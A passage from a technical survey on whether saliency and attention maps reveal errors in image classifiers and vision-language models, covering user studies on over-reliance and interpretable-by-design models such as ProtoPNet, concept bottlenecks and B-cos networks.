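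*Mind's Eye* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, reports a correlation of 0.34 between attention to the correct option and accuracy, which rises to 0.41 after a correction like the one Zhang and colleagues used. When the models answered correctly, attention to the correct option averaged 0.24, against 0.16 for the other options. When they answered wrongly, attention to the option they chose did not differ significantly from attention to the correct one. A correlation of 0.41 accounts for about 17 per cent of the variation in correctness, too little to judge single answers by.

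These results can be compatible. The relevant region can receive more attention than the rest of the picture when the model answers wrongly, and even more when it answers correctly. The tasks also differ. Reading a small sign requires fine detail, so a model can attend to the sign and still misread it, whereas a model that misses an object altogether may never attend to it.

A user without annotations can't check whether attention is on the right region and may judge an answer by how focused the map looks. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested whether focus predicts correctness in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, using 3,090 questions. Correctness had a correlation of 0.001 with the number of separate bright regions and −0.012 with how widely the attention was spread. A classifier trained on 11 features of the attention maps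 was only 52 to 55 per cent accurate at predicting whether an answer was right. Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) present the same results from the same data in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, so the two papers count as one study.

Attention contains some information about errors. A more elaborate classifier, using attention from all 32 layers of one model, ranked a right answer above a wrong one 72.5 per cent of the time. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state did so more than 95 per cent of the time on POPE for two of the three models. The model's consistency across ten answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.43 with correctness. Attention maps are therefore a poor way to detect errors, even though the model's internal state contains information about them.

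Zhang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Mann and colleagues measured attention in models with at most 32 billion parameters. These measurements require access to a model's internals, which the providers of many commercial systems don't offer.

### Unfaithful or incomplete

An attention map exactly records certain numbers in the model's computation. If it covers the right region and the answer is wrong, the map may correctly show where information came from without showing what the model did with it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving each model an enlarged crop of the annotated region along with the original picture. For answers that covered less than 0.5 per cent of the picture, BLIP-2's accuracy rose from 12.13 to 55.76 per cent and LLaVA-1.5's from 39.38 to 69.95 per cent. The models had been attending to the writing but had received too little of its detail.

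Cropping to the region highlighted by the model's own attention also helped, raising LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA from 47.80 to 55.17 per cent. Crops based on the gradient with respect to the pixels helped less. That gradient was sometimes large in areas of uniform colour, such as blue sky, so Zhang and colleagues multiplied it by an edge filter, which means the resulting maps follow edges by design.

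Liu and colleagues darkened the parts of a picture that received little attention and asked the question again. The share of exact answers rose by 3.6 to 11.1 percentage points across eight models. For four of these models, including the one with the largest gain, the attention map came from a different model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because extracting their own attention took too much memory. The other four used their own attention and gained 4.6 to 6.5 points, which is better evidence that a model's attention contains location information that is not used in its answer.

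Mann and colleagues hid the 30 per cent of patches with the most attention, and accuracy fell by 8.2 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 for PaliGemma. This suggests that the models use those patches, though hiding a random 30 per cent might also lower accuracy. They also traced how the correct answer gains its lead over other answers inside the model. At the layer where right and wrong answers differed most, between 47.6 and 82.1 per cent of the growth in that lead came from the steps that process each token separately, which an attention map doesn't show.

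This evidence suggests that when attention falls on the right region, the map is incomplete rather than unfaithful. But attention maps can also mislead. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) describes attention sinks, a small set of image tokens that draw attention although they are nearly the same in every picture. A viewer could mistake the bright spots they produce for evidence. A map also depends on when it is taken. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) found that attention to the image peaks within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declines, while attention to the text already generated grows. A map from the start of a long answer may therefore have little to do with the answer's conclusion.

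A map can mark the right place for an answer that didn't depend on the picture. *AnswerMap* (2026) builds maps from a model's answer probabilities instead of its attention. Deleting the marked region changed 57.4 per cent of answers to questions that the model needed the image to answer, and 22.0 per cent of answers to other questions. But the height of the map's peak didn't predict whether the model had needed the image, scoring 0.49 where guessing gives 0.5.

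### A transformer whose patches add up to the score

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* introduced the Hindered Transformer, which avoids several of these problems by restricting how information moves. Patches don't attend to each other, and the classification token only collects information from them, without further processing. The token's final state is therefore a sum of contributions from single patches. Applying the classifier to each contribution gives a map for any class, and the map's entries add up to that class's score. In the three-patch example, this map would be (2.0, 0.49, 0) for "dog" and (2.0, 0, 0) for "cat", because it includes the values that an attention map leaves out.

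The restriction lowers accuracy. The base-size restricted model labelled 75.0 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, against 83.6 per cent for DeiT3-B, an ordinary vision transformer. The restricted model also averages neighbouring patches between some layers, which makes the map coarser. Without this averaging, its accuracy was 71.5 per cent.

In one test, the researchers started from a blank picture, restored the most highlighted regions first and tracked the probability of the predicted class. On ImageNet, the built-in map scored 0.57, against 0.49 for Grad-CAM and 0.40 for rollout on the same network. Rollout again tended to show edges and the general shape of the object. The built-in maps changed a lot as soon as the classifier's weights were randomized, which has no effect on rollout maps.

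The design does not make mistakes easier to see. In a test on bird photographs, the centre of the map fell inside the box around the bird in 93.4 per cent of pictures. The networks classified 76 to 79 per cent of the pictures correctly, so even if every map that missed the bird came with a wrong answer, at least two thirds of the wrong answers had maps centred on the bird. The measure is lenient, since a perfectly even map would be centred on the middle of the picture, where the bird often is. But the example maps in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* show the same pattern, and the paper attributes most errors to features that similar classes share.

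## Experiments on whether maps help people notice wrong predictions

Saliency maps have rarely helped people notice that an image classifier is wrong. In one experiment, they helped people discover that a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, but they did not help people understand why another network confused two species of fox. When a biased model misled doctors, maps that highlighted the irrelevant features it relied on did not restore the doctors' accuracy.

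These experiments measured different outcomes that are easy to confuse. Trust is how convincing people find a model or how closely they follow it. Joint accuracy is how often the person and the model together reach the right answer. Error detection is how often the person rejects a wrong answer.

Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 pictures correctly. Without maps, people accept 68 of the 80 right labels and reject 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so they make 78 correct decisions. With maps, they accept 76 of the right labels but reject only 6 of the wrong ones, so joint accuracy rises from 78 to 82 per cent. People now accept 90 labels instead of 78, and error detection falls from 50 to 30 per cent. The maps have increased over-reliance, the habit of following a model even when it is wrong.

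### Accepting or rejecting a single label

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 experiments with 50 online workers each. They tested Grad-CAM and three models designed to be interpretable. BagNet builds its prediction from a heat map of evidence in small patches, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the picture with patches from training photographs. In one task, workers saw a picture and the explanation for the network's prediction, without any class names, and judged whether the prediction was right. The table gives the percentage of predictions they judged to be right.

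| Method and pictures | Right predictions | Wrong predictions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4 | 67.2 | 5.2 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6 | 57.6 | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2 | 53.6 | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0 | 62.8 | 3.2 |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8 | 55.2 | 15.6 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0 | 64.4 | 1.6 |

Results varied a lot between workers, so each percentage has a margin of roughly 6 to 10 points, and the smallest differences could be due to chance. With every method, workers believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes.

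However, nobody in this task judged predictions without an explanation, so the results show that the explanations did not prevent over-reliance, but not whether they caused it. The workers may have accepted the computer's answers because they expected it to be right most of the time.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared how people judged predictions with and without heat maps. Its 320 lay participants saw a picture, the network's label and its confidence score, and decided whether the label was right. One group saw nothing more. Two groups also saw a heat map, one group's from Grad-CAM and the other's from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small regions that best support the class. A fourth group saw a map from a program that marks the most prominent object without using the classifier.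 The last group saw the three training pictures of the predicted class that most resembled the picture.

The network had labelled a third of the pictures correctly and mislabelled another third without any interference. The researchers had slightly altered the rest to make the network mislabel them. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

| Shown in addition to label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
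|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal perturbation map | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Object map made without the classifier | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM changed accuracy by 0.1 points, with a margin of about 4 points either way. People did significantly better with the similar training pictures than with Grad-CAM or the object map. On dog breeds, they did significantly worse with either the similar pictures or extremal perturbation than with the confidence score alone.

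Nguyen and colleagues also estimated joint accuracy for unaltered pictures in their natural proportions, and the maps seem more helpful here. On ImageNet, people with only a confidence score reached 84.79 per cent, and the best group with a heat map reached 88.77 per cent. A rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence reached 80.79 per cent. Groups with each of the three kinds of heat map scored 6 to 8 points above that rule, including the group whose map was made without the classifier, so some of the gain must come from something other than information about the network. Participants given explanations also tended to accept more labels, except those given the object map. When most labels are right, accepting more of them raises joint accuracy even if people get no better at detecting errors.

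The maps were uninformative because, as Nguyen and colleagues observed, they often highlighted the main object whether the label was right or wrong. The similar training pictures gave people something to compare with the picture being labelled. For example, when the network labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", the training pictures of lorikeets showed a blue and orange pattern that the bird lacked. But for dogs, the training pictures often showed a breed that looked almost identical to the right one. On the altered dog pictures, adding either kind of explanation tended to make people agree with the wrong label, and people did best with the confidence score alone.

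### Choosing between four maps

Rudin objected that readers usually see a map for only one label. The main task in *HIVE* avoids this problem by showing explanations for four classes side by side. The class names are hidden, and the worker has to pick the explanation for the correct class. Random guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time.

When the network had classified a bird correctly, workers chose the right explanation in 71.2 per cent of cases with Grad-CAM, 54.5 per cent with ProtoPNet, 45.6 per cent with BagNet and 33.8 per cent with ProtoTree, plus or minus 4 to 9 points. When the network was wrong, success fell to 26.4 per cent with Grad-CAM, which is no better than guessing, and to 32.0 per cent with BagNet. Kim and colleagues did not report results for ProtoPNet or ProtoTree on wrong predictions. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM scored 51.2 per cent for right predictions and 30.0 per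 cent for wrong ones, and BagNet did worse on both.

Workers also had to say which of the four classes the network had predicted. When shown Grad-CAM maps for birds the network had misclassified, they identified its prediction in 53.6 per cent of cases, about twice as often as they identified the correct class. The maps therefore contained information about which class the network preferred, but knowing this doesn't show whether the network is right. Someone who always picks the map that looks strongest will tend to choose the network's prediction even when it is wrong, which explains the drop in accuracy.

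Workers identified BagNet's prediction in only 50.4 per cent of cases when it had classified the bird correctly and 30.0 per cent when it hadn't, even though BagNet always predicts the class with the most strongly coloured heat map. Kim and colleagues infer that its maps for the leading classes look much alike to people.

ProtoTree's poor result has a different cause. Workers understood how a simple decision tree works, answering 86.5 per cent of questions about one correctly. But each step of ProtoTree's explanation depends on comparing image patches, and workers' judgements of whether two patches looked alike had a correlation of only 0.06 with the model's similarity scores.

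### Predicting what a network will do

People who understand a network should be able to predict its answers, including its mistakes. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 pictures. For each picture, participants could study 12 similar examples, six that the network got right and six that it got wrong. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps of the examples, but nobody saw a map of the picture they had to judge.

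Participants with maps predicted 60.7 per cent of outcomes correctly, against 55.1 per cent without them. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.045), and its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0 to 11 points. On 14 pictures, it is less than one extra correct answer. A participant who always predicted that the network would report the animal would have been right for 10 of the 14 pictures, or 71 per cent.

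Participants did worst at predicting the network's mistakes. Even with maps, they foresaw only 49.2 per cent of the cases in which the network reported an animal that wasn't there and 43.8 per cent of those in which it missed one. Overall, participants with and without maps expected the network to be right in 67.3 per cent of cases, but it was right in 42.9 per cent. Half of them had no maps, so the maps alone can't explain this optimism. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design doesn't support firm conclusions about each type of outcome, partly because it included no pictures in which the network correctly reported no animal.

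The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Features that a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, made up 83.9 per cent of the features mentioned by participants with maps and 54.6 per cent of those mentioned by participants without them. Participants without maps more often mentioned the background or colour. Focusing people on features that a map can highlight could do harm if the network depends on lighting or contrast, which a patch of a heat map can't represent.

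In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) told online workers that a network had mislabelled a picture and asked them to guess which wrong label it had given. The workers saw the correct label and chose from five options, four of them drawn at random. Some also saw five saliency maps of the picture: three from extremal perturbation, one from Grad-CAM and one from SmoothGrad.

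In the first experiment, workers guessed correctly 73 per cent of the time with maps and 81 per cent without them (p < 0.05). However, the two conditions used different pictures, and most workers took part in both. The second experiment used the same 200 pictures for two separate groups of workers. The group with maps guessed correctly 63 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the group without them (p < 0.01).

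Maps lowered accuracy most when the network had confused objects that look alike or had apparently relied on the background or scene. In the second experiment, accuracy fell from 84 to 66 per cent for lookalikes and from 59 to 41 per cent for background errors. Workers without maps may have done better on lookalikes because they simply picked the option that most resembled the object, while the five maps drew other workers' attention elsewhere. For pictures with several objects, where a map could show which one the network had named, maps raised accuracy from 71 to 74 per cent, but this difference was not significant.

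This task measures whether maps help people understand an error, which a developer or someone appealing a decision may need to do. It doesn't measure error detection, because the workers already knew that the label was wrong. The result applies to that particular set of maps, and a single well-chosen map might do better.

### Where maps helped

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) report the clearest success in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 online workers for three tasks, with about 30 people for each type of map in each task. The workers studied 15 pictures in three rounds, along with the network's answers and, in most groups, maps. After each round, they predicted the network's answers to seven new pictures without maps. They therefore had to learn a rule they could apply later, not just find a map convincing.

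One comparison group saw no maps, and another saw maps made from the picture without using the network. The second group matters because any heat map might make people look more carefully.

In the first task, a network told huskies from wolves mainly by the background. The network was wrong on half of the examples, so knowing the animals didn't help people predict its answers. After the third round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1 per cent of the network's answers, against 62.9 per cent for those without maps. The improvements were statistically significant for Grad-CAM (p < 0.001), occlusion (p = 0.01) and SmoothGrad (p = 0.034). Maps made without the network didn't help.

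The second task used leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't tell apart by shape. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly, mostly by speeding up learning. After five examples, people with gradient maps predicted 83.2 per cent of the answers and those without maps 70.1 per cent. After fifteen, the figures were 82.4 and 78.6 per cent. Grad-CAM, the best method for huskies and wolves, had no significant effect on the leaf task.

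In the third task, a network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and it had misclassified half of the pictures. None of the six methods improved people's predictions. After the last round, people without maps were right 58.8 per cent of the time, and the groups with maps scored between 54.1 and 62.6 per cent.

Colin and colleagues propose that a map shows where to look but not what to look for. If the network relies on snow, highlighting the snow is enough. If it relies on ear shape, highlighting the ears of both foxes doesn't show which shape favours which species. They measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked and found that maps were less useful when the regions looked more alike. They tested only three tasks, so other differences between the tasks could also explain the pattern. But the explanation fits Marques's example of the Labrador that a network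 classified as a beagle.

*Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning* (Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues, 2022) supports it more directly. The researchers taught 336 students to distinguish pairs of similar birds. After each guess, one group saw only the correct answer, another saw it with a heat map, and a third saw it with labelled arrows pointing to the distinguishing features. The researchers drew the heat maps by hand to mark the same features as the arrows, so a poor result for the heat maps couldn't be due to an unfaithful method.

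Students with heat maps needed about as many attempts to learn each pair as students without explanations. Those with labelled arrows needed significantly fewer. The arrows and heat maps marked the same places, so the words probably made the difference. In a separate survey, 21 expert birdwatchers rated from 1 to 7 how helpful each format was for identifying a bird. The median was 6.5 for labelled arrows and 2 for Grad-CAM maps. But these studies concern learning about birds, not checking a network. Labels written by an expert could be just as misleading as a heat map if the network relied on other features.

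The usual automatic tests of maps do not predict any of these benefits well. Colin and colleagues compared a standard deletion test with how much each method helped people, and found a weak, if anything negative, relationship. Nguyen and colleagues measured how well maps matched boxes around the object, and found that the correlation with correct decisions never exceeded 0.22. Kim and colleagues found a correlation near zero between this kind of match and workers' confidence in a prediction.

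### Trust despite faulty maps

If people judged a model by its maps, absurd maps should make them more cautious. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested this with 1,058 online participants who estimated people's ages from photographs. A control group saw only the photograph. In the main comparisons, other groups also saw a model's estimate, either by itself or with one of three kinds of map. The first came from integrated gradients applied to the same model and mostly marked the face. The second came from a different model, which had learned to use the brightness of the background. The third was random blobs near the edge of the photograph.

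| What participants saw | Average error in years (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 (9.4–10.5) |
| Model's estimate | 8.4 (7.8–9.0) |
| Estimate and the model's own map | 8.0 (7.5–8.5) |
| Estimate and map from the background model | 8.5 (8.0–9.1) |
| Estimate and random map | 8.7 (8.1–9.2) |

The model's estimate clearly reduced people's error, but none of the maps significantly changed it further. Introducing the model as a fallible teammate called Pat, without a map, also gave an average error of 8.0 years.

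Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close a participant's guess was to the model's estimate. Neither kind of faulty map reduced trust significantly, even for photographs on which the model was far off. The intervals are wide enough to allow for a moderate effect of random maps, so the experiment doesn't prove that people ignore them. Some participants noticed that the maps marked the wall instead of the face, while others accepted the ages because they sounded about right. Asked how understandable and reasonable the explanations were, participants rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.37 for the model's own maps.

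Ignoring the faulty maps did little harm here, because the estimates always came from the good model. People using real software can't be sure their model is good, and a map that marks the wall may be the only visible sign that the model relies on the wall.

People also value explanations more than their performance with them justifies. Participants in *HIVE* rated their understanding of a method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and lowered this to 3.5 once they learned their scores. They said an unexplained model would have to be 6.2 per cent more accurate for low-risk uses, and 10.9 per cent more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving, before they would choose it over an explained one. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) warns of an illusion of understanding, in which a convincing explanation leads people to follow a flawed answer. The paper presents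 an argument without an experiment, and the studies above support it only in part. They show that people often follow wrong answers when they have explanations, but seldom that the explanations are the cause. The best evidence for a causal effect is the increase in agreement with wrong labels on altered pictures of dogs.

### Doctors and a biased model

Doctors might do better than online workers, since they know which features of an image are medically relevant. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomized study of hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and gave a diagnosis. They had no help for some patients and saw a model's predictions for six. Half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of those predictions.

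News reports differ on the number of participants. OR Manager's *Study: AI model explanations fail to combat bias* (2023) gives 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, while AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives 572 clinicians.

Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose significantly, by 4.4 percentage points, when they saw an ordinary model's predictions and explanations. This figure doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions. The researchers also deliberately biased some models, for instance to rely on low bone density in patients over 80. These models seriously reduced the clinicians' accuracy, according to e-HAIL's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan article. The explanations highlighted the irrelevant features but did not help the clinicians recover the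 lost accuracy.

This result is stronger evidence against saliency maps than the confusion between foxes, because the models relied on the wrong evidence, the maps showed it, and the viewers had medical training. The model in the husky and wolf experiment had the same kind of fault, but participants there studied many pictures in a row and had only one thing to learn, while the clinicians saw a few patients and had to diagnose each one. A fault that becomes obvious over many maps may be easy to overlook or excuse in a single case.

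The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates only eight of its studies, or 15.7 per cent, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the prediction. Adding the map raised it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant gain. Because all the surgeons went through the conditions in the same order, practice could account for some of the improvement.

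Another of the eight studies surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated Grad-CAM explanations highly for clarity and trust, but it did not test whether the maps led to better decisions. In a third, 118 people without medical expertise saw one of three types of explanation. Counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the model to change its answer, did significantly better than LIME and LRP on understanding, trust and satisfaction, though higher trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable. Counterfactual images may help because they show what matters in the picture as well as where it is.

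### Online workers, doctors and other professions

Most of the evidence comes from online workers who spent a few minutes on unfamiliar birds or dogs and had nothing at stake if they were wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are far from real uses and recommend tests with people who know the subject. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ImageNet experiment with 11 machine learning researchers. The five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right in 68.00 per cent of their decisions, and the six who saw similar pictures from the training set were right in 76.67 per cent. The groups are too small to prove much, but the result gives no sign that technical expertise makes heat maps useful. Training may not be enough either. Chu and colleagues cite earlier work on a different task in which teaching people to read saliency maps brought no gain when they also saw the model's prediction.

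None of these experiments tested border guards, caseworkers, insurance assessors or police officers. The maps' limits should still apply to them, since a heat map over a face doesn't show a passport officer whether the network has compared the face correctly. It is harder to predict how much these workers would over-rely on a model, which could depend on their workload, who takes the blame for an error, and whether they ever learn that they were wrong. Experts may also reject bad advice for reasons unrelated to the map.

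Experimenters include many wrong predictions so that they can measure how people respond to them, but a system in daily use may be wrong much less often. In *HIVE*, workers who saw Grad-CAM maps of ImageNet pictures rejected 44.8 per cent of wrong predictions and 29.2 per cent of right ones. If a system was wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, a user who rejected predictions at those rates would catch about 9 errors and reject about 286 correct answers. Only about 3 per cent of the rejected predictions would be wrong, compared with 2 per cent if the user rejected cases at random.

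## Image models built to be interpretable, as an alternative

Developers can avoid post-hoc explanations by building a classifier whose computation people can follow. On photographs of birds and cars, such models are about as accurate as ordinary networks. But the best-known design, ProtoPNet, can match image patches that look nothing alike to people, and it displays its matches as heat maps. Defenders of post-hoc explanations reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning, and some researchers now provide formal guarantees for such explanations.

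### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that if an explanation agrees with a model in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and a user who can't tell which cases those are can't trust any of the explanations. An inherently interpretable model avoids this problem because its explanation is its own computation, although this helps only with the parts that people can follow.

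Many developers accept the risk because they believe interpretable models are less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that they must be. Her best evidence comes from data in tables, where each column already means something. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again, needs more than 130 facts about that person. On data from one Florida county, a model with three short rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. In a project on New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent. Being able to interpret the results helped more, because it let the team find and correct problems in the data.

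Limited data usually leaves many models that fit about equally well, which Rudin calls the Rashomon set. She also argues on theoretical grounds that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains an interpretable model. This is a conjecture, and such a model may be hard to find even if it exists.

Images are a harder case because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin concedes that computer vision has no clear definition of interpretability. She proposes imitating experts, who explain a classification by pointing to parts of a picture and saying why they matter.

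### How ProtoPNet reaches a class score

Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues (2018) built a network on this principle, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That*. It begins with an ordinary convolutional network, which turns a 224 by 224 pixel picture into a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each described by a list of numbers. The next layer stores ten prototypes for each class. Each prototype is a list of the same length and comes from a patch of a training picture, such as the head of a particular sparrow.

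The network compares each prototype $p_j$ with every cell $z$ and keeps the closest match. It then multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up to get the score of each class $c$:

$$s_j=\max_z\;\log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\epsilon},\qquad S_c=\sum_j w_{cj}\,s_j$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the similarity finite when a cell matches a prototype exactly. Suppose a network has two prototypes for "dog" and two for "cat", and $\epsilon$ is 0.0001. For one picture, it might find these values:

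| Prototype | Smallest squared distance | Similarity | Weight for "dog" | Weight for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's snout | 0.02 | 3.9 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Dog's ear | 0.05 | 3.0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Cat's ear | 0.20 | 1.8 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Cat's whiskers | 0.50 | 1.1 | −0.5 | 1 |

The dog score is 3.9 + 3.0 − 0.5 × (1.8 + 1.1) = 5.45. The cat score is 1.8 + 1.1 − 0.5 × (3.9 + 3.0) = −0.55, so the network classifies the image as "dog". Anyone can check the sum and see how much each comparison contributed.

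Chen and colleagues start training with the weights fixed at 1 and −0.5, as in the table, and adjust the convolutional network and the prototypes together. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, they use one that draws at least one cell of each picture towards a prototype of its own class, and another that pushes all the cells away from the prototypes of other classes. They then replace each prototype with the nearest cell from a training picture of the same class, so that a real patch can represent it. Finally, they adjust only the weights and push the negative ones towards zero. If those weights reached zero, the scores in the example would be 6.9 for "dog" and 2.9 for "cat", and the network would no longer count a likeness to cats as evidence against "dog".

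For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, ProtoPNet gave a similarity score of 6.499 to a prototypical head of that species and 4.392 to a prototypical wing. It computes scores like these for every class, so a user can compare the predicted class with the others. But the scores don't show whether the prediction is right, and in *HIVE* people believed more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions.

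*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of image models built to be interpretable, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its last layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two. Whether a prototype is meaningful depends on the convolutional network that computes the similarity between the image and each prototype, and that network is as hard to interpret as any other.

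### Accuracy beside ordinary networks

Chen and colleagues trained six types of network, each with and without the prototype layer, on photographs of 200 bird species, cropped to the bird. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Ordinary | ProtoPNet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6 | 76.1 | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1 | 78.0 | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3 | 79.2 | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5 | 78.0 | −3.5 |
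| DenseNet-121 | 80.5 | 80.2 | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2 | 80.1 | −2.1 |

The prototype layer lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average, though it helped the weakest networks and hurt the stronger ones. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 per cent, but gave users 30 prototypes per class to read.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) report newer figures in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*. With ResNet50, their prototype model, AMP, labelled 88.4 per cent of bird pictures correctly, compared with 84.0 for ProtoPNet and 85.1 for the ordinary network. PMG, a black-box model specialised in fine distinctions, reached 89.2 per cent. Across four networks, on both a bird dataset and a car dataset, AMP was always more accurate than the ordinary network and 0.3 to 1.6 points less accurate than PMG.

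These results support Rudin's claim for pictures cropped to a single bird or car. The loss of accuracy can be much larger elsewhere. The Hindered Transformer, which adds up contributions from image patches to get the class score, was 8.6 points less accurate on ImageNet than an ordinary vision transformer. Neither result proves a general rule, because the loss depends on what the designer requires people to be able to interpret.

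### Concept bottlenecks and B-cos networks

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named and then computes its answer from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) writes the prediction as $f(g(x))$. If $x$ is an X-ray, $g$ might predict concepts such as "bone spurs", and $f$ then predicts the severity of arthritis from them. The paper reports task errors comparable to those of standard networks.

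Users can correct such a model. Suppose it gives a picture 0.9 for "long snout" and 0.2 for "slit pupils", and computes its answer as

$$2\times\text{snout}-3\times\text{pupils}=1.8-0.6=1.2$$

where a positive number means "dog". If a person sees that the pupils are in fact slits and changes 0.2 to 1, the result is −1.2 and the answer becomes "cat". A heat map offers no comparable way to repair a wrong answer.

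The training pictures need labels for the concepts as well as for the classes. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) lists this as one of the main limitations, since such labels may not exist. A concept's name can also mislead. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) reports that the learned concepts don't correspond to anything meaningful in the picture. That finding relies on post-hoc methods, so any faults in those methods also affect it.

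B-cos networks change the arithmetic inside the network. An ordinary unit multiplies its input $x$ by its weights $w$, which gives the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them. A B-cos unit raises the cosine to a power $B$:

$$\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\,|\cos\theta|^{B}\,\text{sign}(\cos\theta)$$

With $B=2$, a cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.81, but 0.5 becomes 0.25. A unit therefore responds strongly only if its weights point in nearly the same direction as its input, and training moves the weights toward that direction. *B-cos Networks* (2022) found in tests on CIFAR-10 that this alignment increased with $B$.

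*COMIX* (2025) explains that, for any one picture, the layers of a B-cos network are together equivalent to a single linear operation. The class score is a weighted sum of the input values, so a map of the terms in that sum adds up exactly to the score. However, the weights change with every picture, and the map doesn't show how the network produced them. Like other maps of a single class's score, it can also highlight evidence that rival classes share, unless the user makes a contrastive map.

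### Patches that look alike only to the network

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* whether ProtoPNet's measure of similarity agrees with human judgement. They added imperceptible noise to bird pictures that the network had classified correctly, to move a prototype's best match to a different place. In one example, the prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity score than the real head had received. They tried to move the matches of the five most similar prototypes in each of 200 pictures. At least one match moved in 99.5 per cent of pictures with ResNet-18 and 93.0 per cent with ResNet-34. In the examples they show, the network still identified the species correctly.

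Adversarial training cut these rates to 34.0 and 27.0 per cent but also lowered accuracy, from 75.8 to 56.3 per cent for ResNet-18 and from 79.6 to 58.8 per cent for ResNet-34.

Such noise requires a deliberate attack, but Hoffmann and colleagues also produced a fault that could arise by accident. They compressed the training pictures of 100 of the 200 species into low-quality JPEG files, which might happen if a developer collected pictures from different sources. Three ProtoPNets trained on these pictures were 80 to 82 per cent accurate when test pictures of the same 100 species were compressed, but only 45 to 50 per cent accurate on the uncompressed originals. The networks had learned to use compression as a clue to the species, but their explanations showed matching bird parts and did not reveal this. Adding randomly compressed pictures of all species during training raised accuracy on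 the originals to 76 to 78 per cent and made the similarities less erratic, but did not remove the problem.

The JPEG experiment is a serious objection to the claim that such a model is interpretable by design. The similarities did enter the class scores exactly as the explanation showed, but a reader would have assumed that they measured a resemblance between birds. Hoffmann and colleagues don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They are most concerned about medical images, where a strange match is harder to notice than a bird's head matched to a stomach.

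*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a method for explaining a trained ProtoPNet's prototypes. This may make the matches clearer, but it brings back the kind of separate explanation that ProtoPNet was meant to make unnecessary.

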